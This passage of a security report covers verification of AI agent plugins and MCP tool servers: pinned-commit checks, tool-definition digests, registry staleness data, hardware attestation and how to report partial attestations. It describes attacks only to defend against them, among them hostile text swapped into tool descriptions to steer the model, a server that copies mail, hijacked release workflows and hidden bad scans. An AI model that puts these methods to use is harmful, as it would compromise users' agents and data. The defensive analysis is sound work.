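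The agents requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had installed it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report the approved commit. The attack required no action from a user who already had the plugin.

| Product | Fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Version 2.1.179, June 2026 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Version 0.146.0 |
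| GitHub Copilot | None found as of 27 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned, because Google is retiring it |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small fix: the agent has to compare the code it has installed with the pin and stop if they differ. The first two steps of the verification procedure described earlier do the same thing.

A marketplace can't make this repair, because the agent fetches the code on the user's machine after the marketplace's role has ended. AIR has a commercial reason to stress this, since it sells its own marketplace and filter and advertises that their users were not affected. But AIR's account isn't the only evidence for the main finding, because Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found an entry in OpenAI's change log about verifying plugin commits. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem,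 which is harder to accept because the MCP Registry's maintainers had disclosed their login flaw in May.

Users could easily have missed the fix. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 don't mention it, and Digital Matters found no CVE identifier, the standard label for a known vulnerability. Software that checks for old versions by looking up CVEs would not have warned them. Even in a repaired agent, the check only confirms that the plugin matches its pinned commit. Corelight's problem remains if the plugin then downloads its dependencies from a public registry.

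### Comparing tool definitions

With a remote server, the host has no file to compare with a pin. It does receive the tool definitions, which can change at any time.

A host can add its own check:

1. When the user approves the server, the host converts each tool definition to canonical JSON and stores its digest.
2. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it computes the digests again.
3. If a definition has changed or a new tool has appeared, the host withholds that tool from the model.
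4. The host shows the user the old and new text and asks for a decision.

Checking only at installation would not be enough, as the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA recounts made clear.

Some security tools already look for changed definitions. MCP-Scan, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues include in their survey of defences, inspects definitions before the agent runs. A gateway such as Microsoft's can also catch a change mid-session.

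ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Dan Graves of the security vendor WitnessAI, who considers the lack of such a check the biggest single gap in MCP's security. It is a real gap, but the comparison misses several of the changes that *MCP-38* lists:

| Change after approval | Would comparing definitions reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Hostile text replaces a tool description | Yes |
| The server's address now leads to an attacker's machine | Only if the attacker's definitions differ |
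| New code runs behind the same description | No |
| A dependency becomes malicious | No |
| Many small changes add up to a harmful one | It reveals each change to a definition, but the user may approve them one by one |

The comparison would not have caught postmark-mcp, whose descriptions stayed the same when it began copying mail. It also depends on the first version being harmless. Servers often reword their descriptions for good reasons, and a user who sees a warning every week will soon approve changes without reading them. Signed definitions can reduce the warnings, because the host can accept new descriptions signed by the expected publisher and warn the user only about others. But a dishonest publisher could then change the text without triggering a warning.

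The host should also record which tool definitions were in use at each call. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, the protocol doesn't require a log of tool calls. Without one, investigators may not be able to tell what text the model had read.

### How quickly registry entries change

People who run scans and audits need to know how soon their results go out of date. Bharti (2026) measured part of this in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* by comparing 120 saved copies of the official MCP Registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers over those 89 days.

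Bharti computed one digest for each server's whole entry and another for its description, a text of at most 100 characters. Tool descriptions, rather than this text, influence the model. They come from the running server, and Bharti didn't observe them.

| Time since first observation | Any part of the entry changed | Description changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
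| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The figures for 89 days come from the small registry of early May, so Bharti treats them only as a trend.

A simple projection from daily changes would give a much higher result. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If the changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

```
1 - (1 - 0.0147)^30 = about 36%
```

The measured share was a third of that because the same servers kept changing. Among servers with enough observations, 75% never changed, while the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of the changes. New servers changed the most. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

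An auditor with limited time might therefore recheck the servers that have changed most often. Bharti simulated this policy by ranking servers by past changes to their descriptions and rechecking the top 5%. Among servers already in the registry, this caught only about 20% of those whose descriptions later changed. The share drops to about 10% when servers that joined after the ranking are included.

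The ranking was useful for servers with a history of changes, since those whose description changed in the first half of the period were nearly five times as likely as other servers to change it in the second half. But only 5% of servers had such a history, so the ranking could not distinguish between the rest. About half of the servers that changed were new arrivals with no history to rank. If an attacker listed a harmless server and changed it once, that server would also rank near the bottom until the damage was done.

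Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description as soon as its digest changes, which would have meant about 39 checks a day across the registry. Regular sweeps of the whole registry would cover anything this missed. A weekly sweep would need about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630. Automated scans can keep up with these rates, but human audits can't.

Results from Bharti's own scanner support checking for changes rather than waiting for a result to expire. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 were for descriptions that the registry no longer published, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. In 379 cases the verdict was out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

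Bharti runs this scanner as a commercial service and so has an interest in showing that descriptions need regular automated checks. The data and code behind the main registry measurements are public, but Bharti has not released the scanner's verdicts, so other researchers can't test those.

### Renewing attestations after a change

The same principle applies to signed scans and audits of packages. When a package has a new digest, as calendar-tools 2.3.1 does, the scanner needs to scan it.

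How practical this is depends on how often the code changes. A scan that covered every dependency of Corelight's server would have needed renewal about three times a week, even though the server's own version never changed. Freezing the dependencies first makes renewal manageable, because they then change only when someone decides to update them. Even so, auditors would usually need delta audits to keep up.

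A new attestation also lags behind the change it covers. Until it is issued, someone with a local package can keep the old version, unless that version has a flaw that needs urgent repair. The user of a remote service usually can't, because the operator has already replaced the old version. The user may not even know about the change, since a remote service needn't publish a digest of its code.

### Hardware evidence for remote servers

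The trusted execution environments that Attestable Audit relies on can also provide evidence about a live remote service. The processor signs a measurement, which is a digest of the program loaded into the protected area.

Archestra's *attestable-mcp-server*, a catalogue page for an open-source demonstration, describes how an MCP server can supply this evidence when a client connects:

1. The server starts in the protected area of an Intel processor, which creates a fresh key pair there.
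2. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement and a digest of the new public key.
3. The server includes this statement in the certificate for its encrypted connection.
4. The client checks the statement against Intel's keys and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Anyone can compute that value by building the server from its public source.

The fresh key ties the evidence to the connection. Without it, an operator could show genuine evidence from one machine while another machine handled the user's requests.

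The package's digest, 7c1e, identifies the calendar-tools file, while a measurement would identify the program as the processor loaded it, together with other software in the protected area. To connect the two, the user has to repeat the build or rely on a signed record that links them. A client that demonstrates the check is still on the project's to-do list, so users would have to write their own.

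Large services are also harder to verify because each machine that handles requests needs its own evidence, and the July 2026 revision makes it easier to spread requests over many machines. If the operator decrypts traffic at a shared entry point, the evidence in that entry point's certificate doesn't cover the machines behind it.

According to Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, such evidence shows which code the processor measured, provided that the manufacturer's keys, the processor's built-in software and the measured program are all sound. It doesn't show that the code is safe, because a server with a hidden routine for stealing calendars would produce equally valid evidence. The measurement may also miss code that the server downloads later.

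The protection also has known weaknesses. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from effects such as a program's timing, without reading its memory directly. TEE.fail, the key-extraction attack that Imamura cites, worked even on fully updated AMD and Intel systems.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which an operator with its own hardware has. The evidence is therefore weakest when the user distrusts the operator. Imamura's remedy of using a neutral cloud provider would help here too, but the user then has to trust the provider not to help the operator cheat.

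Siddique also describes cMCP, open-source software that places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs inside a protected area, checks each call against a policy and produces a signed record of the decision, which outsiders can verify. As of July 2026, the record covered only the gateway. For a remote calendar service, it could prove that the gateway had allowed a request to read events, but not which code had answered the request. The developers plan to cover the tool server later.

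## How should partial attestation be reported?

The verifier checks calendar-tools 2.3.1 and finds two valid signatures, one scan of an older file, and no audit. It should report separate results for the publisher, registry, scanner, and auditor, because each kind of gap needs a different response.

### Six possible results

| Result | When it applies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and current | The attestation passes every check for this exact file | Read what the signer found |
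| Absent | The verifier searched and found nothing | Ask for an attestation, or go without if the role is optional |
| Invalid signature | The signature doesn't match the document | Fetch the record again from another source, and investigate if it still fails |
| Signer not authorised | The signature matches, but the trust root doesn't let this signer make this claim | Find out whether the signer changed keys or someone is impersonating it |
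| Outdated or for another version | The attestation is genuine but too old, or covers a different file | Ask for a new one |
| Not checked | The verifier never ran the check or couldn't finish it | Run it again |

GitHub's commit labels show how merging two of these results loses information. By default, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, a commit whose signature GitHub can't verify is labelled "Unverified", while an unsigned commit gets no label. The optional vigilant mode gives every commit one of three labels. The other two require a valid signature, so an unsigned commit is also labelled "Unverified". Readers then can't tell from that label whether a commit had no signature or had one GitHub couldn't verify.

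Bernstein distinguishes between these two. Its six verdicts include "unsigned", "bad signature" and "untrusted publisher", and it uses the same terms in its logs and audit records. None of the verdicts covers an attestation that is too old or a check that didn't run.

Before reporting a scan as "outdated", the verifier should run all the remaining verification steps on the attestation. The procedure described earlier stops at the first failed step, and the calendar-tools scan fails at step 2 because its digest is for a different file. At that point the verifier hasn't yet checked the scanner's signature, so if it reported "clean scan of 2.3.0" straight away, anyone could produce that line with a forged scan. The verifier can run the remaining steps without having the older file.

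An attestation can also be absent for several reasons. *Are we attested yet?*, a website that tracks the 500 most downloaded npm packages, uses different colours for packages uploaded before npm supported attestations, packages that could have an attestation but don't, and packages from build platforms that can't produce one. Switching on a feature would fix the problem only for the second group. The reason matters for tool servers too, because Schipper found only 5,143 of 74,101 MCP servers on npm or PyPI. Most of the others are repositories that users copy and run, with no published package for a build attestation to cover.

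A check that didn't run must never count as a pass. Under *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for registering and finding agents and tool services, a verifier that can't reach the service that lists revoked credentials must not assume that a credential is still active. Nirmata's *Supply Chain Security with GitHub Artifact Attestations and Kyverno* (2026) gives a working example of a policy for Kyverno, a program that controls what may run on a company's servers. The policy requires build provenance from a particular repository, allows 30 seconds for the check, and refuses the software if the check can't be completed.

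### Reporting the finding separately

A valid attestation can contain an unfavorable finding, so the finding needs its own field. In *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, Suzuki and Abe (2026) treat checking a signature, interpreting the document and deciding whether to accept it as separate steps. In an example from *in toto attestations*, Cosign tests an attestation's contents against a policy and reports two errors, an unexpected time and unexpected data, neither of which is a fault in the signature.

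IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft about hardware attestation, uses a format that would suit findings about tool servers. The verifier lists several claims and rates each one "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" or "none". The party that asked for the results then makes its own decision. A scan that found malware would be rated "contraindicated" even if its signature was valid.

The verifier should fill in the finding only if the signer was authorised to make it. In the fake audit described earlier, the publisher of calendar-tools signed a record with the result PASSED. If the verifier displayed "signer not authorised" next to "passed", some readers would notice only "passed".

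### The full report for calendar-tools

The report starts with the name of the file, its digest, the time of the lookup and the places the verifier searched. For calendar-tools 2.3.1, with invented dates and a lookup on 5 December 2026, the rest could look like this:

| Role | Signer | Digest covered | Date signed | Result | Established | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | calendar-tools release workflow | `7c1e...` | 24 November | Valid and current | This workflow built the file from commit `4f0a...` | That the commit is harmless, or that nobody tampered with the build |
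| Registry | Example Registry | `7c1e...` | 24 November | Valid and current | The registry published this file as version 2.3.1 | That anyone reviewed it |
| Scanner | Example Scanner | `b94d...` | 3 November | For another version | The scanner passed version 2.3.0 | Anything about version 2.3.1 |
| Auditor | None | None | None | Absent | The search found no audit | That no audit exists |

The last two columns take up the most space, but without them, "valid and current" in the registry's row looks like approval of the code.

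### What shorter labels hide

**"Verified"** has no fixed meaning. On GitHub, the label refers to a commit's signature. *Style Guide for Attestations UI/UX* (Fox, Harris and Ingram, 2025) says package registries should use it only for their automatic check at upload, which confirms that an attestation's source matches the maintainer's settings. Horizon Shield, which runs a small public register of MCP servers, gives a server this status only if it has also tested whether the tools behave consistently when called. A user who saw "verified" beside calendar-tools couldn't tell which of these checks it referred to, and might assume that the code is safe.

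dotsetlabs' *Countersign* (2026), a tool for checking MCP servers before installation, encourages that assumption. Its sample output lists a valid signature, valid provenance and a policy result, then concludes that the package "is trusted". The output mentions no scan or review of the code. It also gives the provenance of an npm package as SLSA Level 3, although SLSA puts npm's provenance at Level 2.

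Version 2.3.1 of calendar-tools has two of the four attestations. Counting every valid signature would give "3 of 4 signed", but the third signature is for a scan of another file. Even a correct count doesn't show which roles are missing, and if each role is either valid or not, a server can be partly attested in 14 ways. A count also leaves out the findings, so a server could get four out of four even if its scanner and auditor had both signed reports of malware.

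**A single score** lets strength in one role make up for a failure in another. Suppose a tool gives 30 points for the publisher, 20 for the registry and 25 each for the scanner and the auditor. Version 2.3.1 of calendar-tools gets 50, from its publisher and registry. An impostor's copy of a well-known server also gets 50 if it has a clean scan and a favourable audit but no signature from the real publisher. The first server needs a new scan, while the second may be dangerous because the impostor can add malicious code to the next release. Changing the weights would separate these two but create ties between others.

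Other software can misread a short label as easily as a person can. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes programs that search an agent's output for the text "tests: pass" and treat its presence as evidence that the tests ran. Countersign's instructions show users how to extract a single field called `verified` from its results, which invites the same mistake. A safer format has no overall field and keeps the facts about each role together:

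```
"scanner": {
  "result": "other_version",
  "covers": { "version": "2.3.0", "sha256": "b94d..." },
  "finding": "passed",
  "applies_to_this_file": false
}
```

A careless program could still read only the `finding` field, but its author would have had to skip three others in the same record.

### Why signatures don't add up like votes

Counting signatures makes sense only if an attacker has to defeat each one separately. The publisher's and the registry's signatures often don't meet this condition, because both can depend on the same login. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that on PyPI, Sigstore issues the publisher's signing certificate to the same workflow identity that the registry accepts for uploads. The maintainer configures that identity once for both purposes.

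Suppose calendar-tools uses this arrangement and an attacker gets code into its release workflow:

1. The workflow obtains an identity token from the site that hosts the code.
2. Sigstore accepts the token and issues a certificate, and the workflow signs the malicious file as the publisher.
3. The registry accepts the same identity and lets the workflow upload the file.
4. The registry countersigns the file because the upload met all its rules.

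An attacker who breaks into one system can leave the user seeing two valid signatures. The hijacked releases of Ultralytics and TanStack passed through their projects' real workflows in this way.

A second signature check helps less when it misses the same malicious releases as the first. Suppose, hypothetically, that the check on the publisher's signature misses 10% of malicious releases. If the check on the registry's signature also missed 10%, independently of the first, only 1% would get past both. But if every release that gets past the first check comes from a hijacked workflow, the registry will have countersigned all of them, and 10% will still get through.

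The registry's signature is still useful against other attacks, such as the dependency confusion described earlier, in which the package comes from the wrong registry. The report should therefore list both signatures and note that both depend on the calendar-tools release workflow.

### When someone hides a bad result

The auditor's row for calendar-tools would look the same if an auditor had examined version 2.3.1, found a serious problem and sent the report to the publisher, who kept it private. An attacker who controls a download server can also remove a scanner's warning before it reaches the user. In both cases the verifier sees only that a record is missing.

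in-toto addresses this with the rule mentioned earlier, which it calls the monotonic principle: ignoring an attestation must never turn a refusal into an acceptance. Records can also drop out by accident. For example, in-toto requires verifiers to ignore digest types they don't recognise, so a scan that identified the file only by such a digest would have no effect.

The rule that removing a record can never turn a refusal into an acceptance also means that adding one can never turn an acceptance into a refusal. In GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025), for example, one passing attestation is enough, and a bad or malformed one that somebody adds later can't change the result. That suits build provenance, because otherwise anyone able to attach a broken record could block a legitimate release.

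It suits scans less well. Suppose a scanner tests calendar-tools 2.3.1 on Monday and passes it. On Friday the scanner gets a new rule, tests the file again and finds code that copies the user's calendar. Four policies would handle the two scans as follows:

| Policy | Both scans visible | Friday's scan hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if there is a bad scan | Refuse | Admit |
| Admit if there is a clean scan | Admit | Admit |
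| Admit if there is a clean scan and no bad one | Refuse | Admit |
| Admit if the scanner's current list of results shows the file as clean | Refuse | Refuse once the old list expires |

The first policy breaks the rule and would also admit a server that nobody had scanned. The second follows the rule but admits a server that the scanner has since found to be malicious.

The third policy also breaks the rule, but it is better than the second. The second policy would admit every server the third admits, so hiding Friday's scan gains an attacker nothing beyond what the second already allows. When nobody hides the scan, the third policy catches the problem. A verifier should therefore act on any bad findings it receives, but it shouldn't rely on receiving them. Only scanners in the trust root should be able to block a server this way, or a competitor could block one with a false report.

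The fourth policy handles hidden results best, but it also requires the scanner to sign a short-lived list of its latest result for each file. Like TUF's timestamp, the list limits how long an attacker can hide a change. If the list expires after 24 hours, an attacker can hide a bad result for a day at most.

Requiring a role deals with the hidden audit in a similar way. If the policy demands a favourable audit and the publisher hides a bad one, the audit row stays empty and the verifier refuses the server. Requiring a role does not stop the publisher from then hiring a more lenient firm.

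A transparency log makes it harder for a registry to hide a bad scan, because the registry can drop the scan from its own pages but can't remove the log entry without leaving evidence. PyPI (2024) points out that publishing attestations to such a log helps even if an attacker has compromised PyPI or the project itself. To benefit from the log, a verifier has to search it for the file's digest, because the registry may supply only the favourable records.

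A log can't show a result that nobody entered. Li and Xia (2026) warn in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* that an append-only record doesn't prove its own completeness, and that detecting omissions requires other evidence, such as an independent witness or the other party's records. An audit firm could log a notice with the file's digest when it starts work. If no result followed, the verifier could report "audit started on 26 November, no result published". A publisher with something to hide would prefer a firm that didn't log these notices, so the verifier would have to require them from every firm in its trust root.

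### Separating the report from the decision

Two users can read the same report on calendar-tools and reasonably make different decisions, because one keeps a bowling league's fixtures in the calendar and the other a law firm's appointments. The verifier should therefore produce the report first and apply the user's policy afterwards. SLSA's *Dependency provenance*, a draft format for packages that a company takes from outside, lists the verdicts on integrity and the publisher's signature separately from any evaluation against the company's admission policy.

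Most existing tools offer a strict mode and a warning mode:

| Tool | Default | In warning mode | In strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Strict for new installations, warning for the first run in existing ones | Logs the problem and starts the server, even if the signature is invalid | Refuses the server and explains how to diagnose or override the refusal |
| Countersign | Warning | Allows packages without attestations | Fails if any required attestation is missing |
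| ToolHive | Warning | Starts a server that failed the check | Blocks the server |
| Nirmata's Kyverno policy | Strict | Not used | Refuses the software, even if the check couldn't run |

Warning mode is popular because so few servers have attestations to check. A host that required a build attestation from every server would refuse 97% of those in Schipper's collection. Bernstein's default also makes sense for existing users, whose servers might otherwise all stop working after an update. Bernstein counts every unsigned server it lets through, so an administrator can see how often this happens.

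These modes are weak because they handle several different problems with one switch. Bernstein's warning mode admits tool servers with no signature, which is normal, but also those with an invalid one, which is a sign of damage or tampering. With a result for each role, a host can admit unsigned servers and still refuse those with invalid signatures.

A policy can also depend on what the server is able to do. This example covers a server that reads public weather data and one that sends mail from the user's account:

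| Result | Reads public data | Sends mail |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Valid and current | Valid and current |
| Registry | Valid and current | Valid and current |
| Scanner | Optional, but a bad finding blocks the server | Clean scan of this exact version, under 30 days old |
| Auditor | Optional | Code review that covers where mail can go |
| Any invalid signature | Refuse | Refuse |
| A required check didn't run | Try again, then ask the user | Refuse |
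| Limits after admission | No access to files or private accounts | A person approves each new recipient |

The stricter column reflects the greater harm a bad mail server could do, as postmark-mcp showed. The host should choose the column based on the access it is about to grant, not on the server's description of its own tools, which comes from the publisher. Countersign's policies also let users set different requirements for different packages, but its example selects them by name. Names are easier to check than permissions but don't show what a server can do.

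calendar-tools 2.3.1 would meet the requirements in the first column, but that column is meant for servers with no access to private accounts. A company could add a third column for servers that read private data and require a current clean scan in it. calendar-tools would fail until someone scanned version 2.3.1.

The host has options besides accepting or refusing. Li and Xia distinguish between refusing a request, running with reduced functions, quarantining it and referring it to someone else. For calendar-tools, the host could keep running version 2.3.0 while it waits for the new scan, or admit 2.3.1 with an empty test calendar.

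An organisation can also make the decision once for all its users and publish it as a signed verification summary, as SLSA (2025) demonstrates. The summary should link to the full report so that an investigator can later see which roles were missing.

### Wording that doesn't claim too much

OpenAgenet has the most careful wording of the systems discussed here. For each kind of record, Xu states what it proves and what a reader can't conclude from it. These rows are the closest to the four roles, in shortened form:

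| Record | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Registration credential | A registration service processed these materials | That the service is published or ready to call |
| Audit credential | An audit's result for a given scope and time | A permanent guarantee of quality |
| Capability claim | The provider's own description | Official approval |

Xu also forbids combining the stages into one statement that a service is "trusted and available". A different party is responsible for each stage, and one stage can fail while the others succeed.

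Horizon Shield calls the rows in its register "scheduled measurements, not endorsements" and says a server's absence is not a negative verdict. One entry lacks "verified" status because its owner hadn't asked for test calls, which Horizon Shield describes as "an unmeasured condition" rather than a failure. In August 2026 the register had only seven entries, all on Horizon Shield's own domain, so it is more useful as an example of wording than as a source of information about servers.

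Cautious wording matters most where a technical term could be mistaken for a promise. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a signed proof that an agent ran a particular safety check, and warns developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. "Audited" and "scanned" can be misread in the same way. Describing calendar-tools as "scanned" would be misleading. A slightly longer, accurate description is "Example Scanner passed version 2.3.0, and we found no scan of 2.3.1".

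### Is a simple badge better?

Most people installing a calendar tool will skip a seven-column table, but a badge takes a second to read. A warning that appears for almost every server soon loses its effect. At its lowest level, OpenSSF's *Style guide* requires attestation information to be visible but not overpowering, and not to get in the way of choosing a package.

The guide is also the best available evidence on how people read such displays. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) commissioned it for PyPI, npm and RubyGems. Fox and colleagues interviewed package users and tested designs on security experts, developers who know a little about attestations, and people such as data analysts who have never heard of them.

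Attempts to use badges have had discouraging results. The designers tried to reduce attestations to a single icon but gave up because an icon without text helped only people who already understood attestations. OpenSSF's *Style guide* reports a similar problem with badges for SLSA levels, which reassured experts but gave others no reason to find out what the badges meant.

By contrast, text statements that someone had "verified" or "approved" a package's build tested well, and users agreed that they made the package seem safer and more official. Users relied on them most for niche packages with few downloads, as many tool servers are. Some users couldn't interpret the links to build records but still took their presence as a sign of safety, so a display can be popular because users read too much into it.

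Users also often ignored other information when the page listed known security problems. OpenSSF advises using the exclamation-mark icon as little as possible because it draws attention and adds to existing distrust. For calendar-tools, a red icon beside the empty auditor row would look like a failed audit.

These studies show what people understood and preferred, but not whether a display led them to avoid malicious packages. Participants also looked at ordinary software packages rather than tool servers that can read their mail. A better test would give people a mix of safe and harmful servers and compare their choices under each display.

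Even designers who know the subject can name the wrong signer. A mock-up from OpenSSF sensibly shows the file, its checksum and the system that uploaded it, but lists PyPI as the signer instead of the project's own workflow. In a display that covers publishers, registries, scanners and auditors, the same mistake would credit one of them with another's claim.

PyPI (2026) is the first registry to adopt the guide's highest-level recommendations. In July it announced a separate security tab that will clearly show when provenance is missing or has changed. PyPI will also label which facts it supplies itself and which the maintainer supplies and PyPI only checks. By then, only the first phase, a new project page layout, was on its test site.

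The best compromise for tool servers is probably a short summary that expands into the full table. For calendar-tools, it could read: "Publisher and registry confirmed for 2.3.1. No scan or audit of this version found." Users can read this at a glance, and it states the gaps without a warning icon.

A badge is better suited to reporting an organisation's decision than the evidence behind it. Acme can vouch for the claim "Meets Acme's policy for calendar tools", and a user who trusts Acme doesn't need to read the table. The badge has to name the organisation because users can't otherwise tell who awarded it. For example, projects can give themselves the OpenSSF Best Practices badge, according to its page for OpenSSF's *shim-audit-verify*, which also warns that no set of practices can guarantee defect-free software.
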